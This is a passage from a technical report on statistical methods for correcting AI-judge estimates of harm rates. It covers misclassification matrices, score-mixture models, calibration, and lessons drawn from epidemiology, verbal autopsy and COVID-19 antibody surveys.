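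Adjusted count did badly mainly where TPR − FPR was small. On a dataset of results from the computer game Dota 2, its average error was 52 points, compared with 42 for no correction. Using the same type of classifier but choosing the score threshold with the largest TPR − FPR reduced the error to about 3 points. Forman proposed both that rule and Median Sweep, which calculates the adjusted count at many thresholds, ignores those where TPR − FPR is below 0.25, and takes the median of the rest. Both were among the three best methods for two classes, along with DyS, which compares whole distributions of scores. Other methods did best when there were more than two classes.

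Schumacher and colleagues also found that tuning the classifiers rarely improved two-class estimates, and made the best methods' estimates slightly worse. This is surprising, since a larger J should make the correction more precise. Perhaps the tuning optimized accuracy, which can be high even when J is low. For example, when 2% of responses are failures, a judge that passes every response is 98% accurate but has a J of zero.

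The threshold with the largest J is also not always best when failures are rare. In the running example, where the evaluator had 200 labelled failures and 400 labelled acceptable responses, the corrected rate had a standard error of 1.05 points. A stricter threshold might give the same judge a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 99.8%. J would fall from 0.82 to about 0.60, but the standard error would fall to about 0.43 points, because the judge would raise far fewer false alarms. This advantage would barely show in the benchmarks, because their samples cover nearly all possible class shares. Forman noted that other methods might do better when positives are rare, and that showing this would take a much larger benchmark.

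No method is best on every dataset. In the comparison by Schumacher and colleagues, Median Sweep had the smallest error on more datasets than any other method, but it failed badly on one, probably because of how the researchers rounded the scores. *Enhancing Quantification through Meta-Learning* (Gomes and colleagues, 2024) compared 11 methods on 100 two-class datasets. DyS had the best average rank of the 11, but the median estimate from five randomly chosen methods did equally well.

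### Intervals in one field, benchmarks in the other

The machine-learning work concentrated on single estimates. Forman's adjusted count returns one number, moved to 0 or 1 if it falls outside that range. LeQua entrants submitted one set of shares per sample, so methods earned no credit for reporting their uncertainty. Rogan and Gladen's variance formula would have shown that the Dota 2 estimates were unreliable, because J was close to zero. Epidemiologists had also worked out how to divide labels between positives and negatives, and how to avoid bias when the test result determines who gets the reference test.

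Epidemiology lacked systematic testing on real data with known answers. In the simulation by Flor and colleagues, for instance, the test always had the same underlying error rates in the validation study as in the survey. The machine-learning benchmarks used real classifiers on real datasets and showed that the correction sometimes made estimates worse.

Most of these benchmarks share a weakness with the simulations. The artificial prevalence protocol draws positives and negatives at random from the same pool, so it creates only label shift, the condition the corrections need. All four LeQua tasks in 2022 and three of the four in 2024 used label shift. The fourth 2024 task used covariate shift.

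An evaluator with a few hundred labelled responses can combine the two traditions by drawing samples with chosen failure rates and checking how often the intervals contain the known rate. To test whether the judge's error rates carry over to different responses, the evaluator also needs labelled responses from more than one source. For example, the evaluator could measure the judge's errors on one model's responses and use them to correct the failure rate for another model.

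## From two categories to many: correcting a whole harm taxonomy

The Rogan–Gladen correction treats all failures alike, but developers usually want to know how common each kind of harm is. A judge that sorts responses into "no harm", "hate" and "self-harm" can miss a harm, flag a harmless response, or detect a harm but give it the wrong label. Describing all of these errors requires a misclassification matrix, with one row for each true category, instead of a single sensitivity and specificity.

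### The matrix and its inverse

Suppose 94% of 10,000 responses contain no harm, 4% contain hate and 2% contain self-harm. The judge gives each response one label, with these probabilities:

| True category | Label: no harm | Label: hate | Label: self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harm | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Hate | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Self-harm | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

The apparent share of hate includes responses from all three rows:

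0.94 × 0.02 + 0.04 × 0.80 + 0.02 × 0.10 = 5.28%.

The same sum gives 2.74% for self-harm and 91.98% for no harm. If **p** is the list of apparent shares, **π** the list of true shares and M the matrix, then

**p** = Mᵀ**π**, so **π** = (Mᵀ)⁻¹**p**,

where Mᵀ is M with its rows and columns exchanged. With two categories, this is the Rogan–Gladen formula.

The example is small enough to solve by hand. The true shares add up to one, so only the share of hate (h) and the share of self-harm (s) are unknown. Subtracting the labels that harmless responses alone would produce leaves

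- hate: 0.0528 − 0.02 = 0.78h + 0.08s
- self-harm: 0.0274 − 0.01 = 0.04h + 0.79s.

The solution is h = 4% and s = 2%, which leaves 94% for no harm.

As in the binary case, the corrected rates are only as accurate as the estimated error rates. With 400 labelled harmless responses and 100 for each harm, the delta method gives 95% intervals of about 4% ± 1.8 points and 2% ± 1.3 points. The harmless row accounts for 84% of the variance of each estimate.

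### Why not correct each harm separately?

An evaluator could avoid the matrix by asking three yes-or-no questions (hate or not, self-harm or not, no harm or not) and correcting each answer separately. Researchers who estimate causes of death from interviews with relatives, a method called verbal autopsy, long used this approach. King and Lu (2008), in *Verbal Autopsy Methods with Multiple Causes of Death*, showed why it fails. "Not hate" includes both harmless and self-harm responses, and the judge wrongly labels 2% of one group and 10% of the other as hate, so the specificity for hate changes whenever their proportions change.

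Suppose the validation sample contains 200 responses from each category. Half of its "not hate" responses are about self-harm, so the measured false-alarm rate for hate is 6%, although it is 2.2% in the full dataset. The three separate corrections give −1.0% for hate, −0.3% for self-harm and 94.1% for no harm. These add up to 92.7%, and King and Lu note that separate estimates add up to 100% only by chance. The matrix correction gives the right shares from the same validation sample because it uses separate error rates for each true category.

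### Three fields, one equation

Epidemiologists developed the matrix method to study associations between an exposure and a disease when either might be recorded wrongly. According to *Extended Matrix and Inverse Matrix Methods Utilizing Internal Validation Data* (Tang, Lyles and colleagues, 2013), Barron gave the formula for two-by-two tables in 1977. Greenland and Kleinbaum extended it to tables of any size in *Correcting for misclassification in two-way tables and matched-pair studies* (1983).

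Verbal autopsy is closer to the problem of AI judges, since an algorithm assigns one of several causes to each death and researchers want only the share of deaths from each cause. *Regularized Bayesian transfer learning for population-level etiological distributions* (Datta, Fiksel and colleagues, 2018) uses the same equation. In verbal autopsy, as few as 20 to 100 deaths may have a reliable local diagnosis. Some of the algorithms' misclassification rates were 60% or more for children in Tanzania.

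Machine-learning researchers arrived at the equation while studying label shift. In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) imagine a pneumonia classifier that was trained when 0.1% of patients had the disease and suddenly flags 5% of them. They estimate the new shares by inverting the classifier's matrix. They learned only after submitting the paper that epidemiologists had published a version of the method in 1966. The inversion works even if the classifier is biased or badly calibrated, as long as the labelled data include every category in the new data and the matrix has an inverse. Under the same conditions, the share of cases the classifier assigns to each category changes only if the true shares change, so an evaluator can test for a change without new expert labels.

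### Categories the judge confuses

A matrix has no inverse if the judge treats two categories identically. One that nearly does so is more dangerous, because the formula still returns numbers. Replace self-harm in the example with harassment, which the judge finds hard to tell from hate:

| True category | Share | Label: no harm | Label: hate | Label: harassment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No harm | 94% | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
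| Hate | 4% | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Harassment | 2% | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

Among 400 harmless validation responses, we would expect the judge to label four as hate and four as harassment. If it instead labels three as hate and five as harassment, and every other estimate is exactly right, the corrected shares become 6.4% for hate and −0.4% for harassment. Changing one label therefore shifts more than two percentage points from harassment to hate.

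The two harms still total 6.0%. The judge separates both from harmless responses well, so the data determine their combined share but provide little information about how it divides between them. A negative share is a useful warning, as it was in the binary case, but a slightly different sample would have given two positive shares that were just as unreliable.

### Categories with few labels

A misclassification matrix for K categories has K(K − 1) separate error rates, because each row has K entries that add up to one. Three categories need six error rates. A taxonomy of 14 harms plus "no harm" needs 210, but a random validation sample contains few examples of most harms.

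*Architecture Matters* (2026) shows how limited the data can be. It compares systems that answer questions from a document collection in which someone has planted false information. A judge sorted the answers into seven categories, and people labelled 384 of them as a check. The judge agreed with the human label on 86.5% of these. The counts below follow from the published precision and recall.

| Category | By human label | By judge's label | Both agree |
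|---|---|---|---|
| Confident, correct | 210 | 199 | 189 |
| Correct, with detection | 16 | 33 | 16 |
| Uncertain, correct | 13 | 5 | 2 |
| Hedging | 56 | 63 | 47 |
| Uncertain, incorrect | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Confident, incorrect | 57 | 61 | 55 |
| Unknown | 29 | 21 | 21 |

Despite the high agreement, the judge reported twice as many answers "with detection" as the human labels did, and fewer than half as many "uncertain, correct" ones. A correction should remove errors like these. But the matrix has 42 error rates, and six of them would be estimated from the three answers in the "uncertain, incorrect" row.

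A poorly estimated row has little effect while its category stays rare, because its errors count in proportion to the category's true share. In the first example, a random sample of 600 responses would include about 12 involving self-harm, and the uncertainty in that row adds a standard error of only 0.3 percentage points to the estimated 2%. Being able to reuse error rates is one of the method's main advantages, but a category that is rare in the validation sample may not be rare in the next dataset. If the evaluator reuses the matrix on prompts where 20% of responses involve self-harm, the uncertainty from the same 12 labels adds a standard error of 3.0 points.

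Lipton and colleagues' bound on the squared error of their estimates is larger when a category is rare or when the classifier confuses categories. The bound is proportional to 1/σ², where σ is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of joint shares (the fraction of labelled items with each combination of true and predicted category). For a perfect classifier, σ is the share of the rarest category in the labelled data. If the classifier can't tell two categories apart at all, σ is zero.

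### Fitting instead of inverting

The simplest remedy for negative shares is to replace matrix inversion with a search for the shares that best reproduce the judge's counts, allowing only shares that are at least zero and add up to one. Constrained least squares does this by minimising the squared differences between the observed and predicted shares. In the harassment example, it gives 6.0% hate and 0% harassment. That is slightly closer to the true 4% and 2% than the inverted result, but both shares are still wrong by two percentage points, and readers no longer see a negative share to warn them of a problem.

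Datta and colleagues object that this approach treats the estimated matrix as exact. They prefer maximum likelihood, which estimates the shares and the matrix together. Maximum likelihood gives the same shares as inverting the matrix, unless inversion gives impossible shares. In that case, it can adjust the error rates as well as the shares, most easily the error rates estimated from the fewest labels.

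Because a few dozen labels may be too few even for this, Datta and colleagues add a Bayesian prior that pulls the matrix towards that of a perfect classifier. With no labels, the estimate equals the raw shares, and it moves away from them as evidence of error accumulates. The prior also biases the estimate towards the raw shares. In the first example, pulling the matrix halfway to a perfect classifier's gives 4.7% hate and 2.4% self-harm, roughly midway between the raw and true shares. Judges tend to overstate rare harms, so the prior keeps some of that overstatement.

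Pramanik, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *VA-Calibration*, pull the matrix towards a simpler pattern of errors instead. Each true category i has a probability aᵢ that the classifier recognises it. When recognition fails, the classifier picks category j with probability ρⱼ, whatever the true category is. The matrix entries are then

- correct label: aᵢ + (1 − aᵢ)ρᵢ
- wrong label j: (1 − aᵢ)ρⱼ.

This takes 2K − 1 numbers, or 29 instead of 210 for the 15-category taxonomy. With more labels, the estimates can depart from the pattern. The pattern suits a judge that overuses one category whatever the true category is. It is less suitable for a judge that confuses hate with harassment but neither with self-harm, because it doesn't allow for confusion specific to particular pairs.

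The *VA-Calibration* software also leaves a category uncorrected if the rate at which the classifier assigns it varies by less than 0.1 (the default threshold) across the true categories. This check would miss the harassment problem. The judge labels 1% of harmless responses and 50% of hateful ones as "hate", so the rate varies widely even though the rows for hate and harassment are almost the same.

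The corrections can be large. Pramanik and colleagues' correction lowered the number of newborn deaths attributed to pneumonia from 38 to 16 in an Indian study and raised it from 34 to 53 in an Ethiopian one. The true causes of death were unknown, so these figures could not be checked. Half of the 190 Ethiopian deaths were in the category "other", which the software does not correct. Physicians had assigned the causes in the Indian study, but the correction used the misclassification matrix of an algorithm that works similarly.

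Reusing a misclassification matrix from another setting is risky even when the algorithm is the same. *Modeling Structure and Country-specific Heterogeneity in Misclassification Matrices* (2023) found that error rates differ between countries, so a matrix pooled across countries is more precise than one estimated from a single country's data, but biased for each country. An evaluator who pools labels from several models to estimate a judge's matrix faces the same trade-off.

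### What merging loses

Merging categories leaves fewer error rates to estimate and can remove the confusion between them. In the harassment example, the judge flags 90% of cases of each harm under one label or the other, so a merged category has a sensitivity of 90% whatever the mix. The evaluator gets a stable total of 6% but loses the separate rates for the two harms, which the data could not support anyway.

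But King and Lu's objection applies to a merged category, because it mixes harms that the judge may not detect equally well. If the judge finds one harm more easily than the other, the merged sensitivity depends on how common each is. Suppose the judge in the first example flags 85% of hate but only 50% of self-harm. With equal numbers of each in the validation sample, the corrected total is 6.5% instead of 6.0%. Greenland and Kleinbaum similarly warned that a study's error rates need not match the population's when the study's design determines how common each category is.

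Lee and colleagues suggest merging rarely used categories. It seems safer to merge those that the judge confuses with each other and detects about equally often. *Architecture Matters* merged each "uncertain" category with its "confident" counterpart, which raised agreement only from 86.5% to 88.0%, so most of the judge's errors didn't come from confusing the two. The merged categories also can't show whether a system expressed appropriate doubt.

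### Responses with several harms

A response can contain both hate and a threat of violence, and many judges give a separate yes-or-no verdict for each harm. Correcting each harm's rate separately can give the right share for that harm, provided that the judge's error rates for it don't depend on whether the other harm is present. Separate corrections don't estimate how often the harms occur together. The obvious extension assumes that the judge's errors on the two labels are independent, and it can give very inaccurate estimates.

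Suppose a model never produces hate or violence. The judge wrongly flags 2% of its responses for hate and 2% for violence, with a sensitivity of 80% for each. If these errors were independent, the judge would flag 0.04% of responses for both. But if an angry tone tends to trigger both flags, it might flag 1% for both. Correcting each category separately correctly gives 0% for each, while a joint correction that assumes independent errors gives an estimate of 1.6% for responses containing both harms.

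Tang and colleagues' more general method solves this by treating the two labels as one variable with four values: neither, only the first, only the second, and both. The four-by-four matrix then accounts for any dependence between errors in the two labels. They applied the method to two vaginal infections in a study of women with or at risk of HIV. Only the most general model, which allowed dependent errors, fitted the data adequately. They recommend checking both labels on a random subsample of the study itself.

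An evaluator can realistically use this method only for a few important pairs of harms. Ten harms have 1,024 possible combinations, and a full matrix for them would contain more than a million error rates.

### Severity grades

On severity scales, judges mostly confuse neighbouring grades. Lee and colleagues suggest a banded matrix, which sets the error rates between more distant grades to zero. If judges confuse only neighbouring grades, a five-grade scale has 8 error rates instead of 20.

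Using a banded matrix is risky when the top grade is rare. The judge used by Sharma and colleagues was rarely more than one level away from the human rating, which suggests that a banded matrix would fit well. But it rated so few conversations as severe reality distortion that a tiny false-alarm rate among harmless ones could explain most of those ratings, and a banded matrix sets that rate to zero.

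No published study from 2025 or 2026 seems to apply the matrix correction to a real judge with more than two categories. Einwiller and colleagues, for instance, correct a real judge with the two-category formula. The closest example is a simulation by Lee and colleagues, in which a judge grades 1,000 papers on a six-point scale and tends to avoid the extremes. They estimate the matrix from 200 labelled papers and average the results of ten runs.

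| | Strong reject | Reject | Weak reject | Weak accept | Accept | Strong accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True count | 50 | 150 | 300 | 250 | 200 | 50 |
| Judge's count | 40 | 127 | 322 | 312 | 157 | 43 |
| Corrected count | 54 | 150 | 280 | 265 | 195 | 57 |

The corrected counts look good on average, but an evaluator has only one run. The published standard errors imply that the corrected count for "weak reject" was typically off by about 41 papers, compared with 24 for the judge's raw count. The raw count was also closer for "strong accept", and the two were about equally close for "strong reject". The correction clearly helped with the other three grades.

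The judge's average grade, 3.55 on a scale from 1 to 6, was almost exactly right because its errors at the two ends cancelled. Such errors would not cancel on a harm scale where nearly all responses have the lowest grade. An evaluator who needs only the average severity can avoid the matrix by estimating the mean expert grade for each of the judge's grades, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* proposes. In its simulations with three judge grades, this gave narrower intervals than assuming a straight-line relationship when the true relationship was curved. Like predictive values, these means change with the true share of responses at each grade, so the expert labels must come from a random sample of the responses under study.

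## Using judge scores without a pass or fail threshold

Many judges give each response a score, such as a grade from 0 to 100, which the evaluator turns into a verdict by choosing a threshold. Most of the methods so far use only the verdict. Using the score itself can make the corrected failure rate more precise, and it removes the need for a threshold. However, some score methods work when the true rate changes and others fail badly, and the two kinds are easy to confuse.

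### What a threshold discards

Suppose the judge in the running example places each response in one of four score bands, and a flag means a score in either of the top two.

| Score band | Share of all failures | Share of all acceptable responses | Expected count in 10,000 | Failures in the band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 87% | 8,536 | 0.1% |
| Fairly low | 10% | 10% | 1,000 | 2% |
| Fairly high | 25% | 2.8% | 324 | 15% |
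| High | 60% | 0.2% | 140 | 86% |

Sensitivity is still 85% and specificity 97%. But the threshold puts 324 doubtful responses and 140 nearly certain ones into one group of 464, and the Rogan–Gladen correction treats them alike.

The corrected rate can also depend heavily on the threshold. Pugh, Fosdick and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating cutoff values for diagnostic tests to achieve target specificity*, analysed coronavirus antibody tests from 186 nursing staff. They set the threshold in seven ways, all aiming for a specificity of 99.5%. For one test, the corrected share of staff with antibodies ranged from 29% to 64%.

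The highest estimates came from strict thresholds that detected only about 30% of known positive samples. If 29% of the staff had antibodies, the strictest threshold should have flagged about 16 people, but it flagged about 34, a difference that chance alone is unlikely to explain. Antibody levels among these staff probably differed from those in the known positive samples. An evaluator who used only one threshold would not have noticed this discrepancy.

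### Fitting the whole distribution

The scores of a dataset are a mixture of two distributions. If a failure receives score s with probability f₁(s) and an acceptable response receives it with probability f₀(s), the share of all responses with that score is

g(s) = π·f₁(s) + (1 − π)·f₀(s).

When the only scores are "flag" and "pass", this is the identity behind the Rogan–Gladen formula. If the judge uses more scores, each one gives an equation for the same unknown π. Because of sampling error, no single π will satisfy all the equations exactly, so the evaluator looks for the value that fits them best.

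One way is maximum likelihood. If tₖ responses fall in band k, the evaluator chooses the π that maximises

Σ tₖ · log[π·f₁(k) + (1 − π)·f₀(k)].

Histogram matching instead chooses the π whose predicted band shares are closest to the observed ones. HDy and DyS both work this way. HDy measures closeness with the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the shares.

Probabilistic adjusted count is simpler because it uses only average scores:

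π̂ = (average score − average among acceptable responses) / (average among failures − average among acceptable responses).

If the four bands have scores of 5, 30, 70 and 95, the average score is 10.9 overall, 9.5 for acceptable responses and 77.8 for failures. The estimated failure rate is therefore (10.9 − 9.5) / (77.8 − 9.5), or about 2%. *Exact fit of simple finite mixture models* (2014) extends this approach to more than two categories.

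The table shows the standard error of the estimated rate for 10,000 responses when the evaluator knows both score distributions exactly. The strict threshold flags only the top band.

| True rate | Usual threshold | Strict threshold | Likelihood, all four bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.26 points | 0.20 points | 0.19 points |
| 20% | 0.48 points | 0.55 points | 0.47 points |

Probabilistic adjusted count has a standard error of 0.24 points at a true rate of 2%. The likelihood method does better because it gives more weight to the scores that most clearly separate failures from acceptable responses. A well-chosen threshold does almost as well, but the best threshold depends on the true rate, which the evaluator doesn't know.

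In practice, the evaluator estimates the two distributions from labelled responses. With 200 labelled failures and 400 labelled acceptable responses, the standard error is about 0.5 points, compared with 1.05 for the usual threshold. This improvement is less reliable than it looks because only 0.2% of acceptable responses reach the top band. Nearly half of validation samples of this size would contain no acceptable responses in that band, and the estimate would then treat every top-band response as a failure.

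*Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* (Igiraneza, Fraser and Hinch, 2025) handles this uncertainty by estimating π and both distributions together. Its method, Precise Quantifier, adds the labelled counts in each band to the likelihood and reports a range of plausible rates. In simulations, it gave narrower intervals than 11 other methods without losing coverage, provided that the classifier was fairly good and the validation sample was more than half the size of the unlabelled one. When there were far fewer labels than verdicts, as is usual in AI evaluations, this advantage disappeared and the method of Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker did about as well.

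Igiraneza and colleagues also tested ways of choosing the bands. Eight bands worked better than four, but 16 or 32 sometimes made the intervals too narrow. They recommend bands with equal numbers of labelled responses over bands of equal width. When they pushed all of a classifier's probabilities towards "positive" without changing the order of the items, only the equal-width bands lost accuracy.

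The Saerens method needs the failure rate in the classifier's training data, but an AI judge that wasn't trained for the task has no such rate. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) substitutes the average probability the model gives on a set of development examples. In a simulation with distorted probabilities, this average worked at least as well as the true rate. The estimates got worse as the distortion increased, especially when the model was underconfident, but stayed much closer to the truth than uncorrected ones.

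### Antibody surveys without cutoffs

Epidemiologists had used mixture models for antibody levels before 2020. The pandemic gave them a new reason to do so, because thresholds work worst when infections are rare and tests are imperfect. The tests were imperfect, and infections were still rare in many places.

Bouman, Riou and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating the cumulative incidence of SARS-CoV-2 with imperfect serological tests*, simulated surveys of 10,000 people in which 1%, 4% or 8% had been infected. They estimated the two antibody distributions from 5,000 known cases and 5,000 uninfected controls. The Rogan–Gladen estimates were right on average, but they varied more than the mixture model's estimates when infections were rare or the test was weak, and some were negative. The mixture model also gave narrower intervals than a Bayesian method based on thresholds.

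In the simulations, larger validation samples could make up for a smaller survey, and vice versa. Bouman and colleagues counted a survey as successful if its estimate was within 25% of the true rate and within two standard deviations of it. With a good test and a true rate of 8%, 90% of surveys succeeded when they had 3,000 participants and validation samples of 750 cases and 750 controls. With 2,500 cases and 2,500 controls, 1,000 participants were enough to reach the same success rate. These validation samples are large for AI evaluation, and 8% is higher than the rate of most harms.

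The mixture model still underestimated infections when the known cases were all severe and the survey included people without symptoms, whose antibody levels were lower. Bouman and colleagues corrected this by adding a third distribution of unknown position and estimating it from the survey. An evaluator could do the same for subtle failures that the validation sample lacks. But in these simulations the test perfectly separated severe cases from controls, so the task was easier than it would be with most judges.

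In *Quantifying previous SARS-CoV-2 infection through mixture modelling of antibody levels*, Bottomley, Otiende and colleagues (2021) analysed antibody surveys from Kenya. They suspected that the known cases, sampled a median of 21 days after a positive test, had unusually high antibody levels. So they estimated the distribution of levels among infected people mostly from the surveys, assuming only its general shape and a plausible distance from the distribution among uninfected people. The fitted models implied that the standard threshold detected 65% of past infections, compared with the 93% measured in the known cases. The estimated infection rates were on average 1.44 times those from the threshold method.

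The intervals were generally wider, because the model had to use the survey data to estimate what the known cases would otherwise have provided. The model was also sensitive to variation among uninfected people. When Bottomley and colleagues pooled blood donors from all regions, the model estimated that 44.3% had been infected, although the regional estimates averaged 18.9%. Background antibody levels differed between regions, and the model wrongly attributed some of that variation to infection. A judge that gives higher scores to harmless medical questions than to harmless cooking questions could cause the same error.

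*Estimating prevalence from dried blood spots without using biological cut-offs*, a study of hepatitis C, warns that mixture models are hard to fit when few measurements belong to one of the groups. Estimating the distribution of judge scores among failures without labelled failures is therefore unlikely to work for rare harms.

### Which probabilities have to stay fixed

Mixture methods assume that failures have the same score distribution in the labelled data and the new dataset, and that acceptable responses do too. This is the label shift assumption applied to scores, and it allows the true failure rate to differ by any amount between the two datasets.

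Calibration methods use the labelled data to estimate the probability that a response with a given score is a failure, then average these probabilities over the new dataset. They assume that the probability for each score is the same in both datasets. Under label shift, however, it changes with the true failure rate, as other predictive values do. In the running example, 69% of responses in the "fairly high" band are failures when the true rate is 20%, but only 15% are when it is 2%. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) derives the same adjustment for this change as the Saerens method.

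The table compares the methods under two kinds of change. In the first row, the true rate is 20% in the labelled data and 2% in the new dataset, while the two score distributions stay the same. In the second row, the labelled data have a true rate of 2%. The new dataset has twice as many responses in the "fairly high" band and fewer in the "low" band, but the share of failures within each band stays the same.

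| What changes | True rate | Calibration | Mixture, by likelihood | Rogan–Gladen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true rate | 2.0% | 6.8% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| The number of borderline responses | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 6.0% |

In the second case, the mixture model at least shows that something is wrong, because its best fit predicts about 350 responses in the "fairly high" band when there are about 650. The Rogan–Gladen formula reproduces the single apparent rate exactly, so its fit can't reveal the problem.

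The probability of failure at a given judge score can differ between datasets, even if an expert's label depends only on the text of a response. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) explains that even if the assumption of a fixed probability holds for full items, reducing them to something simpler, such as a score, can break it. Two very different responses can both score 70, and the probability of failure at that score can change if the new dataset contains more of one kind.

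*Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Pinterest that estimates how much of what users see belongs to categories such as AI-generated images. A language model labels a daily sample, and the system uses these labels to estimate the share of positives in each score band of a cheaper classifier. It then relies on the calibration assumption to apply the same shares to about 100 experiments a day. In roughly 300 checks, the system's 95% interval contained the language model's own estimate 92% of the time. A figure somewhat below 95% is expected because the language model's estimate also has sampling error.

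In one experiment, the estimated differences between groups were less accurate. When Pinterest filtered out high-scoring content in two categories, the system estimated reductions of 1.03 and 0.49 percentage points, while direct labelling gave 0.70 and 0.31. Xu and colleagues also warn that the share of AI-generated images at a given score may differ between art and home decor, in which case a single calibration would be biased for both.

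### Causal Judge Evaluation

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) presents a calibration method for AI judges and compares it with the Rogan–Gladen correction. The main experiment used 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people chat with anonymous models. Five model configurations, one of them instructed to confuse and mislead the user, answered every prompt. A cheap judge, GPT-4.1 nano, scored each answer from 0 to 100. GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much, supplied the reference scores, so the experiment tests agreement with a stronger model, not with people.

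The method has three steps:

1. Fit a curve that predicts the reference score from the judge's score on a small labelled sample. The curve may never fall as the judge's score rises. An optional version also uses the length of the answer, because judges often favour long ones.
2. Average the predictions over all answers, then add the average prediction error on the labelled ones.
3. Calculate the interval by resampling prompts and refitting the curve each time, so that it includes the uncertainty about the curve.

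Calibration reduced the typical error in a configuration's average score from 8.3 to 2.3 points on a 100-point scale. Intervals around the raw judge averages never contained the true value, while the calibrated intervals contained it about 95% of the time. The ranking of configurations improved less because the raw scores already ordered 91% of pairs correctly. Calibration with answer length raised this to 94%.

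Landesberg and Narayan also check whether a curve fitted to one configuration works for another. They label 50 to 200 of the other configuration's answers and test whether the curve's average prediction error is zero. Three of the four other configurations passed. For the misleading one, the curve overestimated quality by 31 points.

The comparison with Rogan–Gladen used 9,999 pairs of answers, in which the first answer was better 50.5% of the time. Both methods estimated that rate using the same judge, GPT-4o mini, and the same number of labels. The judge's average J was about 0.41. Landesberg and Narayan tried five thresholds for Rogan–Gladen, and the table shows the results for the best one.

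| | Calibrated scores | Rogan–Gladen |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error | 0.4 points | 6.1 points |
| 95% interval | ± 1.5 points | ± 13.6 points |
| Coverage | 96.4% | 98.9% |

The calibrated intervals were nine times narrower, but partly because the two methods use the labels differently, not only because of the scores. With balanced classes and many unlabelled pairs, calibrating the plain verdicts would itself make the intervals about 1/J, or 2.4, times narrower. The remaining gap is surprisingly large, perhaps because J was well below its average in some conditions. In a related test by Landesberg and Narayan, the typical errors were 0.9 and 3.2 points, a ratio of less than four.

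That test also changed the share of first-answer wins in the labelled set while leaving the other pairs unchanged. When the share was 30% instead of about 51%, the calibrated estimate was 14 points too low, and when it was 70%, the estimate was 14 points too high. The Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed within 0.7 points of the truth on average. With the 30% share, calibration moved the estimate only about a third of the way from the labelled set's rate to the true rate.

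Landesberg and Narayan conclude that calibration is better when the labelled set matches the data under study, and that Rogan–Gladen is more robust when evaluators can't control the labelled set's balance. This matters a lot for harms, because evaluators often add extra failures to the labelled set. Landesberg and Narayan did not test a mixture method, which could have used the scores without requiring the balance to match. Their comparison also used a rate near 50%, so it doesn't show how large the advantage would be at 2%.

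### Coarse, clustered and changing scores

Scores from 0 to 100 may contain much less information than their range suggests. If a judge gives nearly every response either 10 or 90, its scores are effectively pass or fail verdicts. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* notes that language models tend to give similar judgments and avoid extreme categories.

Scores also cluster at the low end when positives are rare. At Pinterest, about 80% of a sample drawn in proportion to views fell in the lowest tenth of the scale, which left fewer than 200 of 10,000 labelled items in each of the higher bands. Xu and colleagues therefore sample high-scoring items more often and weight the results to compensate. For some categories, they merge neighbouring bands until each contains enough labels and positives.

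New models can receive scores that were rare in the labelled data. In a programming test by Landesberg and Narayan, 31% of the answers from a deliberately bad configuration scored below the range where the curve had many labels, and the curve overestimated the configuration's pass rate by 28 points. In the same test, GPT-4o mini's scores for its own answers overestimated its pass rate by 6.5 points after calibration on another model's answers.

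A new version of the judge may use the scale differently even if it ranks responses equally well. Suppose an update moves one in every 100 acceptable responses from the "low" band to the "high" band. If the evaluator keeps using the old score distributions, the mixture estimate in the running example rises from 2.0% to 3.5%, although the model under study has not changed. The evaluator can re-estimate the distributions without new expert labels by scoring the old labelled responses with the new version.

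## 2020: Bayesian estimates and bounds when test accuracy is poorly known

The accuracy of a correction depends on how well the evaluator knows the judge's error rates, and evaluators often estimate those rates from a few labels or from other datasets. In April 2020, an argument over a COVID-19 antibody survey made the same problem famous in epidemiology. Bayesian statisticians responded by treating sensitivity and specificity as unknowns and estimating them together with the infection rate. Around the same time, several economists instead reported the range of infection rates consistent with the data and a few mild assumptions.

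### Fifty positive tests in Santa Clara County

The survey was the Santa Clara County one described earlier, in which 50 of 3,330 residents (1.5%) tested positive. In the preprint, researchers at Stanford University estimated that 2.5% to 4.2% of the county's residents had been infected, or 50 to 85 times the number of confirmed cases. This implied that the virus killed only 0.12% to 0.2% of the people it infected, while estimates from places with outbreaks ranged from 0.5% to 1%.

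The published range is higher than the raw rate because the researchers weighted their volunteers to match the county by sex, ethnicity and zip code. In *Using Bayesian analysis to account for uncertainty and adjust for bias* (2020), Andrew Gelman and Bob Carpenter object that the weighting left out age and spread 50 positive tests over 58 zip codes. People at higher risk may also have been more eager to volunteer.

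The larger problem was specificity. In validation, the test had given the right result for 399 of 401 uninfected samples and 103 of 122 infected ones. A false positive rate of 2 in 401, or 0.5%, would produce about 17 of the survey's 50 positives. But two false positives are too few to estimate the rate precisely. *Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests* (Toulis, 2020) gives an exact 95% interval of 0.06% to 1.79%. At 1.5%, well inside that interval, 3,330 uninfected people would produce 50 positives on average.

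### A model with three unknown rates

Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, reanalysed the survey with a model that fits on a few lines:

- 50 positives ~ Binomial(3,330, p)
- p = π·Se + (1 − π)(1 − Sp)
- 399 negatives ~ Binomial(401, Sp)
- 103 positives ~ Binomial(122, Se)
- π, Se and Sp ~ Uniform(0, 1).

The first line treats the survey as 3,330 independent tests, each positive with probability p. The second is the identity behind the Rogan–Gladen formula. The next two use the validation samples to estimate specificity and sensitivity. The last is the prior, which treats every value from 0% to 100% as equally likely before the data are considered. A computer then draws thousands of combinations of π, Se and Sp in proportion to how well they fit all the counts. The spread of π across these draws includes the uncertainty about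 the test, and no draw of π can be negative.

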